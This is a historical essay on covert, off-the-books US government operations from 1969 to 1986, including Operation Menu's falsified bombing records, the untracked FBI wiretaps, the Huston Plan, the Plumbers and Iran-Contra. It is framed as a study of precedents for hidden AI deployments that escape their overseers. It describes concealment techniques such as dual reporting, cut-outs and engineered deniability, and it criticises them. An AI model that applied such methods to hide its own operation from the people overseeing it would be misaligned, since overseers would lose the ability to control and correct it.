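# Off-the-books operations inside the US executive branch, from the Plumbers to Iran-Contra, and what they suggest about hidden AI deployments

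## What makes a government operation off the books

Between 1969 and 1986, officials in the White House, the National Security Council (NSC) staff and the US armed forces ran several operations outside the chains of command, budgets and records that law and policy prescribed. Military officers filed false reports of bombing raids on Cambodia. A White House unit known as the Plumbers broke into a psychiatrist's office in 1971, and money from President Nixon's re-election campaign paid for the 1972 burglary of the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate building. In the Iran-Contra affair of 1984–1986, NSC staff members arranged missile sales to Iran and spent part of the proceeds on the contras, the armed groups fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. These cases are an obvious place to look for precedents for a shadow AI deployment, meaning an AI system that officials run for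 government purposes without the knowledge of the people responsible for authorising and overseeing it.

An operation is off the books when officials omit it from the budgets, files and reports that overseers rely on, or falsify its entries there. A sanctioned operation has an order from someone with the legal power to give it, money that Congress has appropriated, and a record that an overseer can read. It can still be secret, as many lawful government activities are. Only eight members of Congress may know of it, and the record may be kept in a safe. The line of offices responsible for ordering, funding and reporting the operation is its sanctioned chain.

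### The money

Article I of the Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". On the ordinary reading, a president who wants an operation that Congress will not fund must change Congress's mind or give the operation up. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel whom a court panel appointed to investigate Iran-Contra, relied on this clause in *The Operational Conspiracy*. He took it as a guarantee that public money is spent only on purposes that the people's representatives have approved.

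An operation can be supplied off the books with equipment as well as cash. In the summer of 1983, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) feared that Congress might refuse it money for the contras in the next fiscal year. According to the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1988), the agency asked the Defense Department for free military equipment that it could give the contras even if Congress cut off aid. The department would not give the equipment away, and the plan failed.

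The Appropriations Clause is harder to apply to money that never enters the Treasury. Admiral John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser in 1986, and Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, the NSC staff officer at the centre of Iran-Contra, believed that a president could turn to private donors and foreign governments when Congress refused him money. The Iran-Contra committees rejected this, holding that every government operation must run on appropriated money or on funds that the appropriate committees of Congress know of and can control. The wording of the clause does not fully support their position, since a foreign donation to a Swiss account was never in the Treasury. Their case rests more on the clause's purpose, because a refusal to fund something means very little if the executive can raise the money elsewhere.

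Eight Republican members dissented. Cheney, Broomfield and colleagues argued in *Minority Report* that Congress could not constitutionally stop the president or his agents from encouraging others to give. That is a respectable defense of encouragement, but a much weaker defense of an official who decides how to spend the money.

### The order

The National Security Act of 1947 created both the NSC, a council of the president and his senior foreign-policy and defence officials, and the CIA. Congress told the council to assess the country's "objectives, commitments, and risks" in relation to its military power. It put the CIA under the council's direction, to advise the council, evaluate intelligence, and perform "such other functions and duties" related to intelligence as the council might direct. The NSC staff's job is to advise and coordinate for the council, not to run operations such as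 buying aircraft or supplying a guerrilla army.

In 1947, James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, asked the director of central intelligence whether the CIA could conduct covert action. According to the Iran-Contra committees' report, the director replied that it could if the NSC approved and Congress appropriated the funds. The exchange shows that officials understood authorization, funding and execution to be the jobs of three separate bodies.

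The NSC staff has grown in importance since then, according to the Tower Commission, which Reagan appointed to examine the NSC after Iran-Contra. The council's legal status also came into dispute because of the Boland Amendments, the laws that restricted aid to the contras. The president's own Intelligence Oversight Board had decided that the NSC was not an intelligence agency, according to the Levin Center's *The Iran-Contra Affair*. The Independent Counsel argued that the council was plainly involved in intelligence activities, because a presidential order made it the highest body for reviewing and directing them.

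### Findings and notice to Congress

A covert action is a government operation abroad meant to influence events while hiding the government's role. For most of the Cold War, Congress paid for such operations without regulating them. It began to regulate them with the Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974, after revelations about covert military operations in Southeast Asia (Cumming, 2006) and allegations that the CIA had worked to destabilise the Allende government in Chile.

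Hughes-Ryan barred the CIA from spending money on operations abroad, other than intelligence collection, unless the president found each one "important to the national security of the United States". This determination became known as a finding. The president also had to report the operation "in a timely fashion" to the appropriate committees of Congress, of which there were six at first and eight by 1977. The government could still deny an operation publicly, but the finding made the president identifiable within the government as the person who had approved it.

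The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 changed the reporting rule to require every department and agency involved in intelligence, not only the CIA, to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant planned operations. In extraordinary circumstances, the president could limit advance notice to eight members of Congress: the chairmen and ranking minority members of the two committees, and the party leaders of both houses. If he gave no advance notice, he had to inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why. The committees could not veto an operation, but they could object, and Congress could refuse to fund it further.

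The drafters of the 1980 intelligence oversight law deliberately left ambiguities in it to win the executive's agreement, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence acknowledged in *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1988* (1988), its report on a bill to tighten the rules. The duty to inform Congress applied only "to the extent consistent with due regard" for the constitutional powers of each branch and for the protection of secrets. Senator Walter Huddleston, the law's sponsor, thought that the president could constitutionally withhold advance notice only when there was no time to give it. After Iran-Contra, the Justice Department claimed that the need for secrecy also justified withholding it, and that "timely" notice could be delayed indefinitely.

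A second weakness was that the 1980 law left the finding requirement where Hughes-Ryan had put it, on the CIA alone, so another part of the government could in principle run a covert action without a finding. Reagan closed the gap in December 1981 with Executive Order 12333, which extended the requirement to all covert action and reserved covert action in peacetime to the CIA unless the president chose another agency. But a president can change an executive order without anyone's approval, and his staff can forget about it. When the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence asked Donald Regan, the White House chief of staff, about the presidential directive on approving covert actions that was in force during the Iran arms sales, he said he did not know about it. Congress did not define covert action in statute until the intelligence authorisation act for fiscal 1991, as Conner notes in *Intelligence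 Oversight*.

### Four things that look alike from outside

A lawful covert action hides the government's role from foreigners and the public but not from its overseers. In December 1981 Reagan signed a finding that authorised the CIA to support the contras, and Congress later capped the programme at $24 million for fiscal 1984. According to the chronology in the Iran-Contra committees' report, the administration assured Congress of its purpose, and the minority wrote that Congress agreed to it. The Levin Center writes that the administration bypassed Congress when it started the operation, but the official accounts are probably the better guide here. Best (1996) warned in *Covert Action* that the line between covert action and military special operations is not always clear.

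In a diplomatic back channel, officials talk to another government without going through the usual embassies or announcing the talks. The American conversations with Iranian officials in 1986, among the first face-to-face meetings between the two governments in five years, would have been a back channel if the United States had not also sent Iran missiles. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence saw less danger in secret talks than in covert action, because negotiators have to anticipate a public debate over the results.

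A secret but authorised programme need not disguise the government's role. Its budget or purpose is classified, but people entitled to see the papers can see them. In December 1985, for example, Congress passed an intelligence act with a classified schedule that allowed a limited sum for communications equipment and training for the contras.

A parallel apparatus consists of people, money and communications that officials organise to do government work outside the authorised chain. One example was the Enterprise, the network of companies and Swiss accounts that Richard Secord, a retired Air Force major general, and Albert Hakim, a businessman, ran for the contra supply and Iran arms operations, largely at North's direction. A member of Congress with every security clearance could have read the authorised budgets and findings without coming across it.

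An operation can be only partly authorized. Reagan signed a finding for the Iran arms sales in January 1986, which gave them a kind of authorization, but no finding covered sending the proceeds to the contras.

### Cut-outs and deniability

A cut-out is a person or company placed between two parties so that neither can be traced to the other. In February 1986 the Enterprise was the cut-out in the sale of 1,000 anti-tank missiles to Iran. It took payment from the Iranian middleman, paid the CIA for the missiles and arranged delivery. An Iranian looking at the transaction would see a company, as would an American auditor who found the account.

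The Iran-Contra committees describe a chart that Hakim had drawn up to show how such a network could survive exposure. One "collecting" company would receive all the money until it became too visible, and the organisers would then replace it with another they had ready. "Treasury" companies would hold funds for different regions, and separate "operating" companies would buy weapons or fly aircraft, so that losing one company would not expose the rest. The arrangement also left it unclear whether the network was public or private. Hakim testified that whoever designed it "could have their cake and eat it too", since it was a private organisation when that suited them and something else when it did not.

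Deniability is an arrangement that lets a superior claim not to have known. Covert action requires some deniability, because an operation is no longer covert once the government admits its part. But Hughes-Ryan was supposed to end deniability inside the government. The Senate inquiry led by Frank Church in 1975–1976 found no proof that presidents ordered the assassination of foreign officials, yet some senior officials believed that presidents had secretly approved it. Many in Congress concluded that the approvals had been deliberately vague.

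The habit survived into Iran-Contra. Poindexter testified that he chose not to tell Reagan about the diversion of Iranian arms money to the contras, to give him "deniability". In May 1986 he told North by computer message to stop discussing his operational role with anyone else, including the director of central intelligence, and to "generate a cover story" that Poindexter had ordered him to stop. A superior who arranges a false order to stop is permitting his subordinate to continue, while preparing a defence for himself in case the operation is exposed.

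### Why officials go outside, and what is wrong with it

Speed is the most practical reason officials have offered for working off the books. When North wanted a ship for a covert operation in April 1986 and the Defense Department had no suitable one, the Enterprise bought a small Danish freighter, the *Erria*, "practically overnight", as he put it. North then tried to charter the ship to the CIA, which objected to a price several times the going rate and doubted that the operation could stay secret, because the ship had already carried arms to Central America. The *Erria* spent the rest of the year on errands that came to nothing. An ordinary review would have raised objections like the CIA's before anyone bought a ship.

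The risk of leaks is a better reason for not telling Congress. Cheney and colleagues thought the administration had good grounds to distrust Congress with secrets, and added that some of the administration's own officials may have leaked to halt policies they disliked. But the 1980 law allowed the executive to tell only eight members, and the officials who ran Iran-Contra never used that option. Ordinary notice had also been workable. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (admittedly judging its own work) found that in the early 1980s it had heard about covert programmes before they began, and that the executive had modified some of them in response.

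Another reason for secrecy was to avoid obstruction by Congress. The minority described a "political guerrilla warfare" over foreign policy, in which Congress used vague and constantly changing laws to impose its own Central America policy. Poindexter said that he "did not want any outside interference". But Congress is entitled to interfere. The Independent Counsel pointed out that even if North and his colleagues had found a loophole in the Boland Amendments, hiding their work denied Congress the chance to decide whether to close it. Even the minority called the deception a fundamental mistake and thought that Reagan should have vetoed the strictest amendment and argued the issue in public.

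The deepest disagreement is about the president's constitutional powers. The minority argued that an unconstitutional statute violates the rule of law as much as breaking a constitutional one does. In December 1987 Charles Cooper, an assistant attorney general, told the Senate that a fixed deadline for notifying Congress would infringe the president's authority over extremely sensitive operations. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence replied that the president does not have sole authority over covert action, since Congress must fund it and may have to deal with any war that results.

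Even if the president's lawyers are right, their argument protects a president who makes a decision and does little to protect a subordinate who decides in his place and keeps him from knowing. Cheney and colleagues, who wanted a strong presidency, recognized this. They argued that the Constitution gives the president discretion in return for accountability, and that Poindexter undercut the power he was using by keeping the diversion from Reagan.

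Another worry is mistakes. In excerpts printed in the Los Angeles Times (1987), the majority of the Iran-Contra investigators described a few senior officials who "believed that they alone knew what was right". People in that position hear few objections, and the outsiders they hire may have different goals. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Tower Commission Report*, the Tower Commission cautioned that private individuals may be after "personal financial gain" and foreign governments may have their own aims.

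### Five questions for every case

Five questions help describe an off-the-books operation. The first is who authorised it. A signed order, informal approval and a subordinate's guess at what the president would like are very different things, and the people involved often have reasons to blur them. The second is who paid, and whether Congress could have refused the money. The third is who did the work, which might be career officers, White House aides or hired outsiders whom no agency supervised. The fourth is how they hid it and from whom, since keeping a secret from an enemy differs from keeping it from the secretary of state. The fifth is how it came out. It matters a good deal whether an auditor found the operation or it was exposed when one of its planes was shot down.

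## False records inside the ordinary system: the Cambodia bombing and the White House wiretaps, 1969–1971

Officials can take an operation off the books without private money, shell companies or hired outsiders. In the secret bombing of Cambodia, the president gave the order, the secretary of defence and the Joint Chiefs of Staff passed it down, and Air Force crews flew the missions in Air Force planes, on the military's regular budget. The operation was off the books because officers falsified the records of where the bombs fell. The wiretaps that followed were a smaller case of the same kind. FBI agents tapped telephones in the usual way but left the taps out of the bureau's regular index.

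### The decision to bomb in secret

Cambodia was officially neutral, but its ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, let North Vietnamese and Viet Cong forces keep at least 15 bases along the border for fighting in South Vietnam. In February 1969 General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Vietnam, renewed a request to bomb them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017), Nixon agreed on 15 March and insisted on secrecy. The North Vietnamese and the Cambodians would obviously notice the bombing, but Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, hoped to keep it from Congress and the press.

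Kissinger later wrote that the administration meant the secrecy to be temporary. It expected Cambodia or North Vietnam to protest and planned to acknowledge the first strike then. But North Vietnam denied having troops in Cambodia, so it could not easily protest that they were being bombed. Even if Kissinger's account is right, it explains only a few weeks of secrecy, and the concealment lasted four years. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, said he had supported the bombing but "wanted it public".

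B-52s flew the raids from 18 March 1969 to 26 May 1970 and dropped more than 100,000 tons of bombs. Planners named the six target areas after meals (the first was "Breakfast"), and the whole programme became known as Operation Menu. Published counts of the missions range from 3,630, in the coverage of the 1973 Senate hearings in TIME's *The World*, to 3,875, in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Eisenberg's *This Is Not Frivolous, Mr. Chairman* (2026) gives 3,695.

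### How dual reporting worked

Dual reporting means keeping a false record in the ordinary system and a true one in a restricted channel. B-52s from Guam already flew regular raids on South Vietnam, so planners disguised each Menu mission with an ordinary order for a target on the South Vietnamese side of the border. On Guam, the commander of the air division privately told the pilots and navigators their real destination, and the rest of the crew did not know. Kissinger had wanted to keep the destination from everyone on board, but the pilots and navigators had instruments that would show they were over Cambodia.

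Radar crews on the ground guided the bombers to the point of release. Major Hal Knight supervised these crews at Bien Hoa air base in South Vietnam. On the afternoon before a mission, a courier brought him the real targets in a plain manila envelope. His crews calculated the bombing data and sent the new coordinates to the planes that night. On its final run, each bomber passed over or near the cover target and dropped its bombs on the Cambodian side of the border.

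Knight then burned every piece of paper that showed the real location. Eisenberg recounts that Knight also telephoned an official in Saigon, whose name he did not know, and reported that "the ball game is over". The post-strike report gave the coordinates of the cover target in South Vietnam. The commanders who knew about Menu followed the real strikes through back-channel messages, which were kept out of the ordinary files.

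The Air Force used these reports to order fuel, bombs and spare parts, so a B-52 that burned fuel on an unrecorded flight would have puzzled the supply staff. The false reports were therefore accurate about almost everything except where the bombs fell. In August 1973 the Pentagon told Congress in its defence that people without a need to know "could not perceive a difference between Menu and any other sorties", which also explains why the method worked.

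In a November 1969 memorandum that Laird initialled, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recommended that 41 B-52s hit Cambodia while others actually bombed the cover targets in South Vietnam and Laos. According to TIME, Wheeler wrote that this would provide "a credible story for replies to press inquiries".

### Who knew

Few people in Washington knew about the bombing. Laird and the Joint Chiefs did, but the secretary of the Air Force, the civilian head of the service that was dropping the bombs, did not. At the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which owned the bombers, the commander and one operations planner knew.

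Kissinger briefed a handful of congressional leaders at Nixon's direction. By the summer of 1969 five members knew about the bombing: Senators John Stennis and Richard Russell, and Representatives Mendel Rivers, Gerald Ford and Leslie Arends. Yet Wheeler testified in 1973 that Nixon had personally ordered him not to disclose it "to any member of Congress". A supporter of impeachment reminded colleagues of this testimony in a debate recorded in WPA Film Library's *Impeachment Hearings*. Both accounts can be true if the White House wanted to choose for itself which members to tell. All five had reason to be sympathetic or discreet, and none could have put the bombing to a vote without revealing it.

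No law in 1969 required the president to give more notice. The finding requirement came five years later and would not have covered Air Force bombers anyway. The constitutional objection was that Congress could not use its powers to declare war and control spending over a campaign it did not know about. When Nixon announced a ground invasion of Cambodia on television in 1970, B-52s had been bombing the bases there for more than a year, but he told the country that the United States had left them alone for five years because "we did not wish to violate the territory of a neutral nation".

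### Knight's letter and the 1973 hearings

On 9 May 1969 William Beecher reported in the New York Times that American B-52s had raided bases and supply dumps in Cambodia. Congress and the public barely reacted, and the military kept filing false records of the raids for another year.

Knight raised his misgivings about the false reports with a superior. He then received two bad effectiveness ratings, failed to win promotion and left the Air Force. In December 1972 he wrote to Senator William Proxmire, a well-known critic of the Pentagon. Proxmire passed the letter to Senator Harold Hughes, a member of the Armed Services Committee, who did not use it at once.

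In March 1973 the Senate committee asked the Defense Department for its records of air operations in Cambodia, and the department sent a report that listed no B-52 strikes before May 1970. Whoever compiled the report may have acted in good faith, since the ordinary files would have shown the earlier strikes as raids on South Vietnam. This is probably the most troubling detail of the case, because the committee had the legal standing to ask for the records and asked for the right ones, but the report it received was wrong.

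On 12 July General George Brown, who had commanded the Seventh Air Force in Vietnam during Menu, appeared before the committee for confirmation as Air Force chief of staff. Hughes asked him whether the United States had bombed Cambodia before May 1970. Brown asked for a closed session and then said that it had. The committee called Knight, who testified that he had helped falsify the records of at least two dozen missions. On 16 July James Schlesinger, by then secretary of defence, acknowledged the bombing, and the Pentagon conceded that higher authorities had approved the destruction of documents.

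In further testimony at the hearings, which ran into August, former Air Force captain George Moses said he had been instructed to falsify reports of fighter-bomber strikes in Cambodia after the 1970 invasion. Wheeler had told the committee that such strikes stayed within 30 miles of the border, but TIME reported that Moses said some were 100 miles inside Cambodia. His testimony suggests that once a military service has a procedure for reporting false locations, it can use it for other purposes.

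### The administration's defence

The officials agreed that the bombing was justified but disagreed about who was responsible for the records. Laird said he had approved "a separate reporting procedure" but no falsification, and that he had not known about the burning. He held to this after the committee released the memorandum with his initials on it. Kissinger called the falsification "deplorable" and said the White House had neither ordered it nor known of it. In his memoirs, though, he described it as "the double bookkeeping the Pentagon had devised".

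Wheeler had the better legal argument. Under military law, a charge of falsification depended on an intent to deceive, and he said there was none, because the key people in the chain of command knew the truth. This argument might protect a major who filled in the form as he was told, but it protects the people who designed the form less, since the committee relied on the same records in March 1973 and drew the wrong conclusion. General Bruce Palmer, who served in Vietnam and considered the bombing "perfectly legitimate", thought the arrangement forced the military to lie in public and had nothing to do with keeping secrets from the enemy.

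Defenders also claimed that Sihanouk had agreed to the bombing. In 1968 he had told an American envoy that he would "shut my eyes" to the pursuit of communist troops in unpopulated areas. But at a press conference on 28 March 1969, ten days after the first raid, he said he had always opposed the bombings, according to a statement a committee member read out in the 1974 debate (WPA Film Library holds the footage). The Defense Department estimated that 4,247 civilians lived in the six target areas. Sihanouk's 1968 remark was not consent to fourteen months of B-52 raids on places where Cambodians lived, although his reluctance to draw attention to the raids at the time suited Washington.

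### Why the impeachment article failed

The three articles in the House Judiciary Committee's *Impeachment of Richard M. Nixon* (1974) deal with the Watergate cover-up, the abuse of executive agencies and Nixon's refusal to obey subpoenas. Representative John Conyers proposed another article, which charged Nixon with concealing the bombing of Cambodia from Congress and giving Congress "false and misleading statements" about it. The committee rejected it on 30 July 1974 by 26 votes to 12, with all 17 Republicans and nine Democrats against.

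WPA Film Library footage of the debate shows Representative Elizabeth Holtzman listing points that nobody disputed, beginning with Nixon's personal order for secrecy. Members disagreed about whether to impeach him over them. Peter Rodino, the Democratic chairman, wanted articles that some Republicans could support, and he worried that the Cambodia article would turn the impeachment into a vote on the Vietnam War. Delbert Latta, a Republican, said that things happen in wartime that governments do not put on front pages. Walter Flowers, an Alabama Democrat, thought that by the article's reasoning the House might as well impeach Lyndon Johnson after his death.

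John Seiberling's position was the most awkward. He agreed that Nixon had misled Congress about an act of war and called the conduct intolerable, but he would not impeach for "acts of the sort which other presidents have taken with impunity", for which Congress was partly responsible. His argument has some merit, since five members had known about the bombing and kept quiet, but it makes past failures of oversight a reason to allow another. Supporters had tried to keep the article narrow, arguing that a member could believe the bombing saved American lives and still vote against hiding it from Congress. Eisenberg argues that the vote shaped how Americans remember the period, as a story of domestic crimes in which Kissinger's part got little scrutiny.

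### The wiretaps

Beecher's story had a large effect on the White House, though little on the public. Nixon authorised the FBI to tap the home telephones of officials and reporters to find the leak, although nobody knew whether Beecher had relied on a leak from the NSC. Colonel Alexander Haig, Kissinger's aide on the NSC staff, carried the instructions to the FBI. According to the House Judiciary Committee, he said that the order came "on the highest authority", that the taps would last only a few days, and that the bureau should leave them out of the indices in which it recorded every other wiretap.

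By 4 June 1969 the FBI was wiretapping five members of the NSC staff, two reporters and a Defense Department employee. The programme eventually covered 13 officials and four journalists. It ended in February 1971 without catching anyone who had leaked the Cambodia story.

The case of Morton Halperin, an NSC staff member, shows how the purpose of the taps changed. The FBI tapped his telephone on 9 May 1969, the day the story appeared. In July William Sullivan, the FBI official in charge of the taps, reported that this one had produced nothing significant about the leak, and he suggested to Haig that the bureau drop some of the coverage. Halperin left the staff in September but remained an NSC consultant until May 1970. Early in 1970 he began advising Senator Edmund Muskie, a possible Democratic candidate for president. The tap stayed on until 10 February 1971. After Halperin's consulting ended,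 the FBI sent its summaries only to H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff. The summaries from Halperin's tap included reports on Muskie's political activities. The FBI tapped a second Muskie adviser from May 1970, and the summaries from that tap contained no discussion of classified matters.

Whether the taps were unlawful from the beginning is disputed. Nixon's defenders made the plausible argument that a president has a security reason to look for a leak among people who handle secrets. The House Judiciary Committee rejected that reason as a pretext. The committee's case is very hard to rebut for the last nine months of the Halperin tap and for the tap on the second Muskie adviser, because the government was collecting campaign intelligence from people who no longer had access to its secrets.

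### Where the logs went

Because the taps were left out of the index, an ordinary search of FBI files would not find them. But J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, still controlled the logs, which created a problem for the people who had ordered the taps. Evidence from the later investigations suggests that in the summer of 1971 Robert Mardian, an assistant attorney general, warned Kissinger that Hoover could not be trusted with the logs. Notes by John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic policy adviser, mention a plan to destroy the records, but the records went to the White House instead. *FBI Wiretaps Nixon Aides, Reporters at Kissinger’s Behest*, a timeline that draws on Carl Bernstein and Bob Woodward's reporting, places them in a safe in Ehrlichman's office.

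Mark Felt, a senior FBI official, told Time magazine about the taps. In 1973 William Ruckelshaus, the bureau's new acting director, learned that the records were missing and opened an inquiry. Investigators interviewed about 40 people in a week and traced the files to Ehrlichman. The missing logs contributed to the dismissal of the criminal case against Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the NSC's own files from Nixon's first term contain no relevant documents on the taps, while the Watergate prosecutors' files contain many, including Hoover's letters to Nixon and Kissinger.

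### The silence of ordinary participants

Because the White House used regular staff, it didn't have to raise money. Congress paid for the fuel, the bombs and the FBI agents' salaries without knowing what it was funding. But using regular staff also meant that many people had to keep the secret. The first Menu raid sent 48 bombers into Cambodia, so after one night at least 96 pilots and navigators knew the truth, as did the radar crews and couriers.

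Most of them kept quiet for a long time. They were under orders, the work looked much like their usual work, and many probably thought that bombing enemy bases was reasonable. Knight objected to falsifying the records. But the planners needed people in his position to burn the real coordinates and write down the false ones.

The White House was already bypassing the FBI's technicians in 1969, when Ehrlichman had John Caulfield and John Ragan, two men later associated with the Plumbers, tap the telephone of the columnist Joseph Kraft. The bureau was still involved in the wider operation. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Sullivan followed Kraft to Europe and arranged for a microphone in his hotel room.

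## The White House Plumbers, 1971

In the summer of 1971 the White House set up its own investigative unit, which had organised a burglary by early September. The FBI's resistance to such work is part of the explanation, but a smaller part than people often claim. In 1970 J. Edgar Hoover had blocked a plan to let the intelligence agencies open mail and break into buildings, and according to this explanation, Nixon's aides concluded that they would have to do such work themselves.

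### The Huston Plan

On 5 June 1970, after a spring of bombings and riots, Nixon met the heads of the FBI, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. Haldeman, Ehrlichman and a staff assistant named Tom Huston sat in. Nixon asked whether restraints on the agencies' methods were hampering them, and he put the four directors on a committee, chaired by Hoover, to study the question. Edwards's *Minority Memorandum on Law and Evidence* (1974), which states the Republican minority's case in the House impeachment inquiry, gives the fullest chronology of what followed.

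The committee finished its report on 25 June. The report gave the arguments for and against lifting the restraints on six methods of collecting intelligence, but made no recommendations. All four directors signed it, but footnotes recorded the FBI's objection to lifting nearly all of the restraints.

Huston then chose from the options and sent his recommendations to Haldeman. He wrote that opening mail covertly was illegal and that breaking into buildings was "clearly illegal: it amounts to burglary", but he recommended both for selected targets. He called burglary "the most fruitful tool" and said the FBI had used it with great success in Hoover's younger days.

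On 14 July Haldeman told Huston that the president had approved, and on 23 July Huston sent the four directors a memorandum putting the changes into effect. Hoover was furious and went to the attorney general, John Mitchell, who took his side. Haldeman soon told Huston to recall the memorandum, and the agencies returned their copies on about 28 July. According to the minority memorandum, the House committee had no evidence that anyone carried out an illegal search, mail opening or wiretap under Huston's memorandum.

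The Huston Plan was an attempt to break the law through the official chain of command. Huston sent the written order to the heads of the agencies that would carry it out. One of them, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, had the standing to object and could take his objection to Attorney General John Mitchell. Nobody in the Plumbers, the unit Nixon created a year later, was in that position.

### A team of their own

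On 13 June 1971 the New York Times began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of American policy in Vietnam. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, had leaked it. Nixon believed that Ellsberg belonged to a conspiracy that might leak more damaging secrets.

Accounts disagree about when the unit was founded. *The Secret History of the Deep State*, a February 2026 essay by the journalist James Rosen, puts the founding in June 1971, but the primary evidence points to July. In a conversation with Haldeman recorded on 1 July, which the Miller Center presents in *You need a team*, Nixon was still calling for someone to set up "a team". Egil Krogh, one of the unit's two directors, recalled in *Integrity* (2007) that the file he received at his first briefing already included news of the Supreme Court's refusal, on 30 June, to stop publication of the Pentagon Papers.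 By mid-August the unit was recruiting burglars, so July is very probably the right month, though the exact day is uncertain.

Krogh had been working on drug policy as an assistant to Ehrlichman. He wrote that at the briefing Ehrlichman closed the office door and told him the president considered the assignment a matter of the highest national security importance. Nixon didn't believe the FBI or the Justice Department could carry out a thorough investigation, and had ordered an independent White House team to start at once. Krogh would run it with David Young, a close aide to Kissinger on the NSC staff. Charles Colson, a special counsel to the president, would supply a third person. The team would report to Nixon only through Ehrlichman.

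Krogh remembered thinking that a team drawn from three staffs, each person loyal to his own boss, would be unwieldy and perhaps impossible to manage. He did not tell Ehrlichman. It was the most critical assignment he had been given, and he felt that it "was not for me to question the wisdom of the structure". He published this account 36 years later, after he had pleaded guilty and gone to prison over the burglary, so it is weak evidence of anyone's exact words. But it is unflattering to him, which makes it more credible. The doubt he remembered having in that meeting was about management, since nobody had yet proposed a crime, but the setting had already persuaded him to keep his objections to himself.

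### Did Hoover's refusal create the unit?

The Huston Plan and the Plumbers involved some of the same senior White House staff. Ehrlichman, who supervised the Plumbers, was in the room when Nixon commissioned the 1970 study that led to the plan. Haldeman passed on Nixon's approval of Huston's recommendations, and Nixon was talking to Haldeman when he asked for a team on 1 July 1971. The minority memorandum said that linking the two matters "strains the facts" because they arose a year apart, the first concerned domestic violence while the second concerned leaks, and "entirely different groups" of White House staff handled them. The first two points are fair, but the third is an overstatement.

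Krogh's memory of Nixon's distrust supports a link, although Krogh only heard about that distrust from Ehrlichman. A remark by Howard Hunt, a recruit to the unit, also supports it. When Hunt proposed a "black bag job" (a secret break-in), he noted that the FBI no longer did them.

However, the FBI was investigating Ellsberg, and its agents had already tried to interview his psychiatrist. It also kept installing secret wiretaps for the White House, including new ones in December 1971. The leak and Nixon's belief in a conspiracy seem enough to explain why he wanted a unit. Hoover's attitude explains only why the unit had to find its own burglars.

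### Room 16

The group was formally called the Special Investigations Unit, and its members worked in Room 16 of the Executive Office Building, next to the White House. The nickname began when Young told a relative that he was helping the president stop some leaks, and she replied that he must be a plumber. For a while, a sign on the unit's door read "The Plumbers".

With Ehrlichman's approval, Krogh and Young added Gordon Liddy, a former FBI agent, and Hunt, a former CIA officer whom Colson had recommended. Hunt had helped to organise the Cuban exiles who took part in the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961.

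The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit later reviewed the unit's work in *United States of America v. John D. Ehrlichman* (1977) and described a group with "no tradition of public service and no clear lines of responsibility". The Miller Center goes further and calls the unit "a small secret police organization" that the president placed above the law. That overstates the size and competence of a unit that closed after a few frustrating months, but it reasonably describes the unit's purpose. No statute had created the unit, and no agency's rules applied to it.

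The unit's main target was Ellsberg. Its members collected every file they could find on him and asked the CIA for a psychological profile. In the House impeachment debate, one representative argued that the real purpose was public relations and that national security "was not the issue". Footage held by WPA Film Library shows the committee's counsel then beginning to read aloud from notes that Ehrlichman had taken in July 1971. Nixon may well have both believed in the conspiracy and wanted something to give to the newspapers. But a psychiatrist's notes would have been much more useful for finding embarrassing stories about Ellsberg than for predicting which documents might leak next.

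### Help from the CIA, and cash from a lobby

The unit's four men needed outside help. In July Ehrlichman telephoned General Robert Cushman, the CIA's deputy director, to ask him to help Hunt. The agency gave Hunt a wig, false identity papers and a concealed camera. Cushman ended the help in late August as Hunt's requests grew. By then the CIA had developed photographs that Hunt and Liddy had taken on a scouting trip to the psychiatrist's office, and it kept copies. The law that created the agency bars it from internal security functions, so both the equipment and the profile of an American citizen were hard to justify.

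The burglary needed money kept out of government accounts. Colson obtained $5,000 in cash from Joseph Baroody, a Washington public relations man, and Krogh passed it to Liddy. Colson later arranged to repay Baroody out of a political contribution from a dairy producers' organisation. The second article of impeachment against Nixon described the unit as "financed in part with money derived from campaign contributions" and accused it of unlawfully using the CIA's resources.

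The White House could surely have found $5,000 in its own budget, but using private money kept the payment out of any record that Congress or an auditor could ask for. It also meant that a lobby with business before the government paid for a crime, probably without knowing it.

### The approval and its condition

Lewis Fielding, the Los Angeles psychiatrist who had treated Ellsberg, refused an FBI interview on grounds of confidentiality. Hunt then suggested breaking in to look at the file. In August Young received the CIA's profile of Ellsberg, judged it superficial, and recommended a "covert operation" to examine Fielding's medical files on him. Ehrlichman approved in writing, on condition that nobody could trace it to the White House.

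At his trial, Ehrlichman testified that he thought he was approving a conventional private investigation. The jury did not believe him, though the D.C. Circuit said there was considerable evidence on both sides. The condition he wrote weakens his account. A president's staff might want to keep even a lawful inquiry quiet, but it is odd to approve an ordinary interview or records check only if it can't be traced.

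Krogh and Young took the condition to mean that no White House employee should enter the office. So in mid-August Hunt went to Miami to see Bernard Barker, who had worked under him during the Bay of Pigs operation. Many Cuban exiles there knew Hunt and respected him as a government agent who had fought for their cause. Hunt told Barker only that the job concerned a traitor who had been passing information to the Soviet Embassy. Barker used that story to recruit Eugenio Martinez and Felipe de Diego.

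The three burglars gave the White House little protection as cut-outs, because Hunt and Liddy both travelled to Los Angeles and instructed them in person. If the burglars had been caught, one of them could have connected the break-in to the White House by naming Hunt, who worked there.

### The night of 3 September

On 2 September the burglars learned that they were to photograph a patient's file and put it back, but they did not hear Ellsberg's name until minutes before they went in. On 3 September Barker and de Diego, dressed as deliverymen, took a case of photographic equipment to Fielding's office, which gave them a chance to unlock the door from inside.

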